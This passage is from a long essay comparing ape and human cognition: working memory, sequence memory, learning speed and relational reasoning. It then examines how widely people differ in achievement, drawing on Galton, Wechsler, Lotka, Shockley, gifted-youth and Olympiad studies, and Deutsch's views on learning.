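The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that chimpanzees can work with only two, or at most three, concepts at a time. Part of his evidence came from wild chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones. This requires relating three objects, the nut, the stone beneath it and the stone that strikes it, and about a quarter of the adults never learn how, although they grow up watching others do it. Read took this as a sign that three is near the chimpanzee's limit. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) defended the estimate against newer work. They put the chimpanzee figure at two, plus or minus one, compared it with Miller's seven for humans, and placed chimpanzees at the level of a child of four or five.

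Cowan's estimate of four items is fairer for comparing human and chimpanzee working memory than Miller's seven, which includes what people gain by rehearsing and grouping. By Cowan's estimate, a person's working memory would be about twice a chimpanzee's.

The popular claim that chimpanzees beat humans at working memory goes back to a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa in Kyoto. Numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. When five numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80% right, but the students fell to about 40%.

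Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, by the economist Jason Collins, reviews the follow-up studies. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people matched Ayumu after moderate practice, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students to outperform him. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a version in which chimpanzees practised for a year, doing four sessions of fifty trials each week, or roughly ten thousand trials in total. They then fell within the human range with five numerals, but with six they got 65% right, compared with 80% for people.

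Other tests also put the species fairly close together. In The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, a researcher reports that chimpanzees tested by their team did about as well as seven-year-old children on a task that required them to keep updating what they remembered. That is well above Read's estimate. Simple storage is not special to primates either. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (Balakhonov and Rose, 2017) found that two carrion crows could hold about four items, much like rhesus monkeys. People hold three or four items in comparable visual tasks, according to *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability*. That experiment also had subjects track coloured balls hidden under cups while somebody shuffled the cups. A grey parrot outperformed children aged six to eight and roughly kept up with Harvard undergraduates.

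Crows can do far less than we would expect if ability depended only on the number of items held in working memory. So any explanation of the ape–human gap that relies on working memory has to involve more than the number of items held.

### Keeping things in order

One candidate is memory for order. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) pooled 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals typically earned a reward for responding after one sequence but not after others. Across species, they made the same kinds of mistake, such as confusing a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with two greens. Some still made these mistakes after thousands of trials. Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals keep a fading trace of each stimulus but no record of the order, so a trace of green is much the same whatever came before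 it.

None of those experiments involved great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. The bonobos did not learn to distinguish two orders of two stimuli in more than 2,000 trials. Five people learned to do so in about 22 trials.

Reindl and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, doubt that this reveals a difference between species. Researchers had compared animals almost entirely with adults, who have spent years counting, reading and listening to music. Reindl and colleagues suggest that young children might perform much more like other primates. They also found that both chimpanzees and people told sequences apart more easily when the events made causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the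 sequence hypothesis*, interpret the same data as evidence for their own view. Culture probably accounts for part of the difference, but it is harder to believe that it accounts for all of it, since Gary Marcus and colleagues showed in 1999 that seven-month-old babies already pick out the ABA pattern in strings of syllables and recognise it in new syllables.

### Trials needed to learn a rule

Comparisons of learning speed show much larger differences. In one old test, an animal sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get this right 90% of the time and monkeys 3,508, and that cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Chimpanzees therefore took about 11 times as many trials as the younger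 children and 23 times as many as the six-year-olds, while monkeys took only 1.6 times as many as chimpanzees. The task is equally arbitrary for every species, so it is hard to explain the difference by a human instinct for this particular problem. Some of the children's advantage may come from spoken hints, or from having played games with rules before.

Ai, Ayumu's mother, began learning numerals with Matsuzawa in the early 1980s and eventually could label sets of up to nine objects. Each new numeral took her about as much training as the one before. Children also start by learning one number at a time. Karen Wynn found in the early 1990s that a child of two or three who can recite "one, two, three, four, five" will often hand over one fish when asked for one, but a random handful when asked for any other number. Some months later the child can give two, then three. At around three and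 a half or four, the child works out that the last word of a count gives the size of the set, and can suddenly produce any number they can count to.

Ai never made that leap, though it is less sudden in children than it looks. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner showed in 2012 that many children who count correctly still don't know that adding one object to a large set means moving to the next word in the list. The order of teaching matters too, because children memorise the list before they know what the words mean, whereas Ai learned each numeral along with its quantity. Irene Pepperberg and Susan Carey reported in 2012 that Alex, a grey parrot who could already label sets up to six, learned the numerals 7 and 8 and their order, then applied them correctly to sets of objects without further training. An ape that had memorised a list might do more than Ai did.

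In 2020, Stephen Ferrigno, Samuel Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon compared how people and monkeys learn recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another of the same kind. Their subjects were macaques, children aged three to five, American adults and adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. All of them learned to touch brackets on a screen in two nested orders, { ( ) } and { [ ] }. They were then shown a new set with only round and square brackets. A subject who had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones would close them in either order, while one who had grasped the nesting would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ].

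The human groups tended to nest the new brackets straight away, while the macaques did so only after additional training. Children with more working memory nested more often. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot object that simple associations between neighbouring symbols could produce the crows' answers, and the same doubt applies to the monkeys. If the monkeys did learn to nest, they learned a structure that many linguists had reserved for people, and the remaining difference is that they learn it more slowly.

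People also vary on such tasks. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, participants predicted where the next box would appear on a screen, in sequences nested one, two or three levels deep. When a four-level sequence first appeared, about 40% got it right. The rest had not yet found the general rule, or couldn't apply it at that depth.

### Do people differ much in learning speed?

Students seem to learn at much the same speed once they start practising, although school experience suggests otherwise. Kenneth Koedinger, Paulo Carvalho and colleagues reported this in 2023 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analysed 1.3 million observations of nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to university, who were using educational software for mathematics, science and languages. After reading or hearing the initial instruction, students in the lower half answered about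 55% of questions correctly, and those in the upper half about 75%. Both groups then gained roughly 2.5 percentage points from each attempt with feedback. At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about ten attempts to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs two or three. The weaker student needs more practice only because he or she starts further behind.

*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* finds the same in general chemistry, from more than 612,000 interactions by students at two-year colleges in the United States. Students' initial knowledge varied strongly with their preparation in mathematics, but their learning rate hardly varied.

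Koedinger's result fits Deutsch's view that most differences between people come from culture and from what they want to learn, but three things limit how much it can show. The data record attempts, not minutes, and one student may think five times as long per attempt as another. The software's designers had already divided each subject into small skills with quick feedback, which reduces the load on working memory. And students' starting points after instruction may depend on how quickly they learned from that instruction and from earlier lessons. Other laboratory work does find stable differences between learners, though nobody has yet found students who gain eleven times as much from each attempt as their classmates. In a 2018 study by Christopher Zerr, Kathleen McDermott and colleagues, adults learned 45 Lithuanian words, and those who needed fewer tests to learn them also remembered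 more of them later.

### More capacity or a break in kind?

Researchers explain these results with two competing accounts of the ape–human gap. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the gap can be explained by growth in information-processing capacity, without anything else new in the human mind. They define this capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They think humans have more of it because the human cortex has more neurons, and that genes set the number of neurons before birth by controlling how long the embryo produces them.

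They argue that a small increase in capacity can make a whole class of ideas learnable. The simplest case is the pattern ABAB. The repetition isn't visible in AB or ABA, so an animal that can hold only three items will never find it, however long it trains. They checked the idea with a program that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. Sequences of up to about four or five items generally had no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise them. Useful patterns appeared only in longer sequences. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four things in mind at once, which people can just about do by Halford's measure but chimpanzees cannot by Read's.

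Their best evidence on language comes from a child and a bonobo whom researchers taught from three months of age to use the same keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. But the bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could follow both "Put some water in the coke" and "Put some coke in the water", which requires attention to word order. He failed on requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", where the grammar is no harder than an "and" but there is one more thing to remember.

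Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to a theorem. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length can recognise only regular patterns, the simplest class, while one with somewhat more memory can recognise nested patterns. This is weaker support than it appears, because the theorem concerns memory that grows with the input, and the memory in a person's head is fixed. By that standard, people without paper can also recognise only regular patterns. The ABAB argument does not have this problem.

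Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that what changed was instead the ability to reason about relations between relations, as a small child does on noticing that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They accept that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps and that animals remember, plan and combine ideas, but they deny that any animal reasons this way. An animal can learn that two things look alike, but on their account only people treat "alike" as a relation with roles that anything can fill. They think that language, reasoning about causes and reasoning about other minds all depend on this ability.

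Joël Fagot and colleagues showed two baboons and two people a set of 16 icons, either all the same or all different, and had them choose another set with the same property. Both species learned to do this and could do it with new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

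Penn and colleagues explain this by supposing that the baboons were judging variety, which information theorists measure as entropy. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has 0 bits. A baboon that judges by variety can easily tell 4 bits from 0 but finds it hard to tell 1 from 0, whereas people treat "different" as a yes-or-no judgment.

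This result is hard to explain on the simplest version of the capacity account, because the baboons failed when they had less to remember. So is the failure of some bonobos to learn the order of two stimuli, since two items should fit into anybody's working memory. Defenders of the account can reply that comparing one pair with another involves four icons, and that an animal that cannot hold them all may fall back on a rough impression of variety, much as Halford's overloaded worker falls back on a simpler task. Memory that fades quickly would also hurt a bonobo who has to wait for the second stimulus, and Cantlon and Piantadosi cite evidence that a monkey's memory in one such task decays about three times as fast as a person's. They can make these replies because their notion of capacity covers speed, duration and communication between parts of the mind as well as the number of items. That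 breadth makes the theory hard to refute, and they admit that measuring capacity directly is a problem.

Some of the animals' successes are hard for Penn and colleagues to explain. Chimpanzees get better at matching relations after learning tokens for "same" and "different", just as children do once they have words for them. Crows have matched pairs of shapes, colours and sizes by the relation within each pair. If the human ability were a new kind of mental machinery, a few plastic tokens should not take an ape so far towards it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass most such tests by reducing the variety in each set to a single value and comparing the values. They are surely right about some experiments, but as a general reply this is hard to test, because almost any success could be put down to some simpler method. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between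 human and nonhuman minds*, adds that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that animals given the same experiences might get further.

Thomas Suddendorf argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the cognitive gap between people and apes looks abrupt because every close relative in between has died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, psychologists might see scores change gradually from species to species and have much less reason to speak of a break.

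The capacity account better explains the trial counts, the partial successes and children's slow development, while the discontinuity account better explains the cases in which animals solve an apparently identical problem by a different method and fail when that method stops working. But a difference in method may come from a difference in capacity, so the experiments so far do not decide between the two accounts. Deutsch's picture of a single jump to universality fits better with Penn and colleagues' account, although they describe a faculty for relations rather than a universal explainer.

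### The spread among people and the distance to apes

Only a few experiments allow a comparison of both distances on the same task.

| Task | People | Apes |
|---|---|---|
| Items held in working memory | 3 to 5 (young adults) | 1 to 3 (Read and colleagues' estimate for chimpanzees) |
| Six briefly shown numerals, in order | 80% correct | 65% correct (chimpanzees after a year's practice) |
| Constantly updating a memory | Seven-year-olds | Chimpanzees at about the same level |
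| Finding the odd object, trials to 90% correct | 96 at age six, 203 at ages three to five | 2,208 (chimpanzees) |
| Telling apart two orders of two stimuli | About 22 trials | No success in more than 2,000 trials (bonobos) |

In working memory storage alone, the best apes and the weakest healthy adults are close or overlap. The gap between a person who holds three items and one who holds five is about as large as the gap between the first person and a chimpanzee. Yet a person who holds three items learns to talk, count and follow a recipe. So either the number of items held does not separate the species, or it matters a great deal around three or four, as the ABAB argument implies, and much less above that.

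People and apes differ far more in how fast they learn a new rule. In these experiments, no spread among healthy people of the same age comes near a factor of eleven. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that they make no argument about differences within a species and that those may have other causes, so their findings are no basis for ranking people on a scale that starts with the chimpanzee.

Learning eleven times more slowly does have large effects over a lifetime, however. If a person needs 10,000 hours to master chess, the low end of Simon and Chase's estimate, the slower learner would need 110,000, more than a working life, and would look incapable of learning it at all. This assumes that the ratio from a game with wooden blocks holds for chess or algebra, which nobody has shown. The bonobos' results in the test of order are a reason to doubt this, because a slow learner's score should rise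 gradually, but after 2,000 trials they had still not learned which light came first.

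## Records of achievement: how far apart people are in mathematics and science

Some records of human achievement show larger ratios than the elevenfold difference between chimpanzees and young children in the odd-object test. Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", collected several in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). In one year, the top student in Cambridge's mathematics honours exams, called the "senior wrangler", earned 7,634 marks out of a possible 17,000. The second man earned 4,123 and the last man on the honours list earned 237, one thirty-second of the top mark. Galton also combined the marks of 200 men from two years in one table. Of these men, 98 had fewer than 1,000 marks and only one had more than 6,000.

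David Wechsler, whose IQ tests psychologists still use, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1935, that people differ much less than they suppose. He gathered about ninety sets of measurements from other people's studies. For each set, he compared the 2nd and 999th people in every thousand, ranked by the measurement, and divided the higher figure by the lower. The psychologist William Stephenson quoted some of these ratios in his 1936 review of Wechsler's *The Range of Human Capacities*: 1.28 for the height of American soldiers, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a learning task.

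Both men could be right, because they used different scales. A ratio between two people makes sense only if the scale has a real zero, as height and time do. IQ has no real zero, because test designers simply set the average at 100. On a modern test, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score roughly 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the designers had set the average at 500 and changed nothing else, the same two people would score 457 and 543, a ratio of 1.2.

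Marks do have a zero, but examiners affect how close to it candidates score by choosing how hard to make the paper. If the paper is easy, nearly everybody gets nearly everything right, and the ratio between the best and worst marks is close to one. The ratio becomes enormous on a paper as hard as Cambridge's, because the weakest candidates get almost nothing. Stephenson raised this objection against Wechsler. He wrote that the 2nd and 999th people scored 50 and 400 in the intelligence test for applicants to University College London, and that a test with more questions would push them further apart.

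A small difference in accuracy is enough to produce Galton's ratios. Suppose two candidates face problems of thirty steps each, and the examiner gives marks only for perfect solutions. One candidate gets 98% of steps right and solves 55% of the problems. The other gets 88% of steps right and solves 2%, so the first scores 25 times as many marks.

Galton saw that the size of the gap depends on what is measured. He thought a senior wrangler could tackle problems more than thirty-two times as difficult as the last man on the list could. But on subjects that both could follow, he expected the wrangler to be quicker by "perhaps the square root of that proportion", which is about 5.7. He gave no derivation, so this is only a guess, but it brings the ratio for his most extreme pair much closer to Wechsler's 3.81.

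### Why a few people write most of the papers

According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than an able person, but that this leads to a vast difference in output, which could explain achievements like Newton's. Counts of scientific papers show how vast the difference in output can be.

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers each chemist had in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, and did the same for physicists in a published history of their subject. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, summarises what he found. If a(1) is the number of people who made one contribution, the number who made n contributions is about

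a(n) = a(1) / n²

Under Lotka's inverse-square law, for every hundred people with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61% of authors should publish only once, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.64, and 1/1.64 is about 0.61. Lotka observed about 60%. If nobody writes more than a hundred papers, the 5% of authors with more than ten write 44% of the total. The exponent isn't always exactly 2, and Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, says only that it is often close. Coile complains that people who extended the law to the humanities misapplied it.

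Lotka's lists leave out everyone who published nothing. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics, included such people when he collected records from government, industrial and university laboratories. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reports that in a typical case more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

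Shockley offered an explanation in 1957, which the ecologist Brian McGill describes in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If p₁ is the probability of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, the scientist's rate of publishing is proportional to the product

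p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of the eight hurdles will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Watching the two work on any one hurdle would not reveal so large a difference.

The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. So the logarithm of output should follow a bell curve, and output itself should have a long tail of very productive people. Shockley found this pattern, called a lognormal distribution, in his data.

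If the eight hurdles are independent, and one person in six is at least 1.5 times as good as the typical scientist at any given hurdle, only one in 1.7 million is that good at all of them. Most people have a mix of strengths and weaknesses. Treating a factor of 1.5 as one standard deviation, a scientist in the top 2% overall would publish about ten times as much as the typical one, and a scientist in the bottom 2% about a tenth as much. If instead people who are good at one hurdle tend to be good at the rest, large ratios become far more common. In the extreme case, where all eight abilities rise and fall together, anyone in the top sixth would publish at least 26 times as much as the typical scientist.

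Some of the limits on human minds combine in the same way. What a person masters in a lifetime is roughly the hours spent learning multiplied by learning speed, so an advantage of 1.5 times in both gives 2.25 times as much mastery. If accuracy and working memory also multiplied, an advantage of 1.5 times in all four would give an overall advantage of about five times. One mind can therefore achieve much more than another without being much better at any one thing.

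But under the model, low output is also a poor sign of low ability. A scientist who is very bad at one of the eight hurdles publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the others, and McGill points out that two of the hurdles involve coping with rejection. His readers proposed other explanations, including that people with good social skills can find collaborators to clear the hurdles they would fail.

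The most serious rival explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings money, students and attention, and these bring more success. Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that this alone could produce a curve much like Lotka's. In his model, each new paper comes either from a newcomer or from an existing author, and each existing author's chance of writing it is proportional to the number of papers they already have. Although everyone in the model is equally able, the number of authors with n papers falls off almost as 1/n² when newcomers are rare.

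### Scores in youth and later careers

To separate ability from accumulated advantage, researchers need to measure ability before careers begin. In 1971 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. He gave twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, the American university entrance test, designed for students about four years older. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish among the top 1% of children because they all get nearly full marks, but the SAT was hard enough to spread out their scores.

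David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues, who took over the study, have followed some of these children for decades. One group of 320 had scores that they estimated only one child in 10,000 would reach. By age 38, 44% of this group held doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults. In a 2008 paper, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared 1,586 participants and found that even among people with the same kind of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at thirteen later produced more patents and scientific papers.

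So differences at thirteen still matter within the top 1%, and there seems to be no level above which more ability stops helping. But the participants had volunteered for a programme that encouraged them to study faster, and a doctorate depends partly on wanting one. In a 2007 analysis of 2,409 participants, the same three researchers found that children's total scores predicted how much they would accomplish, while the balance between their mathematics and verbal scores predicted the field. Those who were relatively stronger in mathematics tended to get patents, and those who were relatively stronger verbally tended to write books.

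*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used a harder test, the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, each country's best school students work on six problems worth seven points each. The study traced the careers of 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 8% won gold, 16% silver and 24% bronze, according to Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World's Math Talent Is Going to Waste*.

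Each extra point at the Olympiad was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later. Someone who scored twenty points more than a teammate could expect about 1.7 times as many papers and 2.4 times as many citations. These ratios are modest by Galton's standards, but they are larger at the very top. A gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best programmes. *Finding Young Einsteins*, a later paper by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, finds that the science Olympiads also identify future scientists, though the mathematics contest is an especially strong signal.

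Winning a medal may itself help a student's career. Agarwal and Gaulé say in their online appendix that they cannot directly test whether a high score causes later success, but they can examine the effect of medals. The organisers set the medal thresholds after marking, so a student who just misses a gold is about as good as one who just gets it. If the medal itself helped, the gold medallist should go on to do better. In *Talent matters*, an earlier draft from 2018, they conclude that the link between scores and later success reflects underlying talent more than success breeding success.

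Opportunity still had a large effect. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same scores. The low-income countries had already found these exceptionally talented teenagers and sent them to the contest, so talented children whom nobody finds presumably lose more.

### Programmers and the ratio of 28 to 1

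Software engineering has a ratio like Galton's. In 1968 Harold Sackman, Warren Erikson and Eugene Grant reported an experiment in which twelve experienced programmers wrote and debugged two programs. On one program, the slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent six, a ratio of 28 to 1. People in the industry came to repeat this figure as proof that the best programmers are dozens of times better than the worst.

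In 1999 the German computer scientist Lutz Prechelt criticized the ratio of 28 to 1 from the study by Sackman and his colleagues. The study compared two ways of working, with half the programmers using a terminal and half handing in their programs and waiting for the results. The ratio came from comparing a person in one condition with a person in the other. Within the same condition, some pairs still differ by more than ten to one. Prechelt also objected that the ratio of the slowest to the fastest depends on only two people, one of whom may have done unusually badly that week, and that it grows with the number of people tested.

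Prechelt proposed comparing the typical member of the slowest quarter with the typical member of the fastest quarter. Across a much larger collection of experiments, the slower of the two usually took around two to four times as long. The slowest and fastest individuals can still differ by much more. If working times follow a lognormal distribution and this ratio is four, the slowest of a dozen people will typically take about 7 times as long as the fastest, the slowest of a hundred about 20 times, and the slowest of a thousand about 49 times. Galton also measured extremes when he compared the best of a hundred men with the last.

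Working time is also the closest of these measures to the resources that limit a mind. When everyone does the same task, most competent people's times are within a factor of four of one another, roughly the range Wechsler found.

### The burden of knowledge

Even the fastest worker has only one lifetime, and there is more to learn every year. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. New researchers can respond by training for longer or learning a narrower part of the subject. If they specialize, they have to work in teams to cover the same ground.

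Jones found all three responses in the records of American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they became less likely to move between fields, and their teams grew. At that rate, training lengthens by six years in a century. That would take 15% off a career that used to run from 30 to 70, unless people also stayed productive for longer. In a companion study of Nobel laureates and great inventors over the twentieth century, Jones found that they began producing major ideas later but did not compensate by staying productive to a later age.

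These trends might have other causes, such as cheap travel, email or the way governments fund research. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union to test the burden of knowledge as an explanation. Soviet mathematicians had worked in partial isolation from the West and were well ahead in some subfields. After the collapse, many of their results reached Western mathematicians almost at once. If the burden of knowledge is real, mathematicians in those subfields should suddenly have had more to learn. After 1990 they formed larger teams than mathematicians in other subfields, specialised more narrowly, and cited more of the older Soviet work. Email and travel had changed for everybody, so they can't easily explain the difference.

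In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch disputed the idea that knowledge must eventually outgrow any one person. He argued that it is becoming easier for one person to understand everything that anybody understands, because deeper theories replace many shallower ones and understanding does not mean memorising facts. For example, physics students no longer need the complicated system of circles within circles that medieval astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, because Newton's laws predict them better and explain much else.

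Jones and Bruce Weinberg found something like this in 2011, when they studied the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. In physics, the share who had done it by the age of 30 rose to 31% in 1923, around the birth of quantum mechanics, and later fell almost to nothing. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote the paper that founded the new theory. For a few years, a young person who had never mastered the old physics was at little disadvantage. So compression does sometimes relieve the burden. The overall trend went the other way, though, which suggests that in most fields and decades new knowledge has accumulated faster than anybody could compress it. (Discovery needs more than understanding does, and Deutsch's claim was only about understanding.)

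### Luck, and the difference between discovering and understanding

A discovery earns credit only once. Galton remarked that different people often make the same discovery independently and at about the same time, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had with natural selection a decade before his remark. Someone who makes a discovery a month after someone else may have understood the problem just as well, but their records of achievement will be very different.

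In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that only a minority of scientists contribute to scientific progress at all. The Spectator (1972) presented this as refuting the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's comforting idea that mediocre researchers do much of the work on which science depends. Galton had earlier been more careful, noting that some able men never had the luck to make a striking discovery, and that others helped science along by a steady flow of suggestions, each too small for anyone to remember. He mentions a member of the Lunar Society, the circle that included James Watt, who seems to have had great influence on the others, though little more than a name survived.

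In 2016, Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues tried to measure how much luck matters. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. In their model, a paper's citations are the product of two numbers. One is drawn at random for each paper, from the same distribution for everybody. The other, Q, is specific to the scientist and hardly changes over a career. A person with a low Q can have one great success, but someone with a high Q gets more citations from the same luck. The model fits the data well, although Q could reflect a good university or well-connected friends as well as a good mind.

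Even a perfect measure of who discovers what would be a poor guide to who can understand it afterwards. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus and nobody else of their time did, so on that measure the ratio between them and an ordinary student is infinite. Yet hundreds of thousands of teenagers now learn calculus every year. Stephenson thought the basic ideas of Newton, Freud and Einstein were within reach of "vast numbers of persons" who never suspected it. He had no data for this, and plenty of people who attend calculus lessons don't learn it. Still, most of the spread in achievement among people concerns things that others can learn once somebody has found them, while the gap between apes and humans includes things that nobody can teach an ape.

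### Deutsch on differences between people

Not everyone learns even the basics. Patel told Deutsch that between 21% and 24% of Americans were at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If such people could not learn to explain quantum computing, he asked, wouldn't the theory of universal explainers be false?

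Deutsch answered that if the problem affects 24% of the population, "it's definitely not hardware". Some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do what an ape does, and they would need repairs to the brain itself. The rest, in his view, lack knowledge or live in a part of the culture that does not use it. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing in his brain stops him, but he will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computing, but could do so.

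The evidence on literacy mostly favours Deutsch. Patel's description of the US government's 1992 survey is not quite accurate. Irwin Kirsch and colleagues reported that many adults at the lowest level could add up an entry on a deposit slip, though others could not. Of the adults at that level, a quarter were immigrants who may have been just learning English, 62% had left school before finishing, and a third were 65 or older. About a quarter had a physical, mental or health condition that limited what they could do, so Deutsch's "definitely" is too strong a claim about them.

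The psychologist Alexander Luria had found something similar in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. He told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many who had never been to school refused to answer, saying they did not talk about what they had not seen. Villagers with only a year or two of schooling usually gave the expected answer. The first group could have drawn the inference, but they did not treat the question as a matter of logic.

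Patel then cited identical twins adopted by different families, whose IQs, he said, correlate at about 0.8. (The best-known study of such twins, run in Minnesota by Thomas Bouchard and colleagues, reported about 0.7 in 1990.) Deutsch replied that researchers cannot control for everything. Perhaps parents unknowingly respond to some feature of a child's appearance, and that treatment affects the child's IQ. Identical twins would share the feature wherever they grew up.

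This is possible but far-fetched. The psychologist Nancy Segal tested a related idea by studying unrelated people who look very alike, and found that their personalities were hardly more similar than those of strangers. She measured personality, not IQ, so her result is only indirect evidence. The studies of separated twins also have weaknesses, since they are small and adoption agencies rarely place children in very poor or chaotic homes.

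Deutsch's stronger reply to Patel was that software can be genetic too, which "doesn't mean it's immutable". A child born with a taste for puzzles will do more of them, and will score higher at fifteen because of both genes and practice. Twin correlations show that genes matter in the environments studied, but not whether they act through the size and speed of the brain or through what a person likes doing. Patel also mentioned a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ, and Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation between brain volume and IQ at 0.24, which is too consistent to be chance but accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

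Evidence on training partly supports him. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each additional year of school raises IQ by one to five points. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points per decade in the twentieth century, much too fast for genes to explain. Wanting to learn also matters, even among the gifted. Researchers offered 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries either an 18-week course in combinatorics or the same material to study alone. About half of those offered the course barely took part. Being offered the course raised exam results by only 0.16 standard deviations, but the researchers estimated a gain of 0.66 for students who engaged fully.

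Other abilities have proved hard to train. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed dozens of experiments on computerised working-memory exercises. They found that people improved at the exercises and at similar tasks, but found no convincing evidence of improvement in reasoning or arithmetic. Similarly, the student who learned to recall almost eighty digits could still hold only six letters in memory.

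In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer compares capacity to the amount a car boot can hold, whatever is in it today. Wechsler used "capacity" to mean ability, so an IQ score measures how many suitcases are in the boot, not how many would fit. Turkheimer is still looking for a good case in which a tester could identify someone who functions poorly and show that they had the potential to do much better. Without a way to do this, nobody can infer capacity from a test score, which is a problem for both Patel's inference from literacy and Deutsch's confidence that almost everyone has spare capacity.

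Deutsch did tell Patel that hardware could explain a difference between people in two cases: when someone's brain is damaged, and when a task takes all the memory or speed that a person has. Reading a driving licence takes far less than that. But Halford's academics ran out of working memory on a five-way interaction even with the chart in front of them, and Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems and often run out of time. Differences in memory and speed should therefore matter most in the hardest mathematics and science, where literacy and culture explain the least about why one trained person succeeds and another fails.

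## Chess and Go: can more time or more people make up for less skill?

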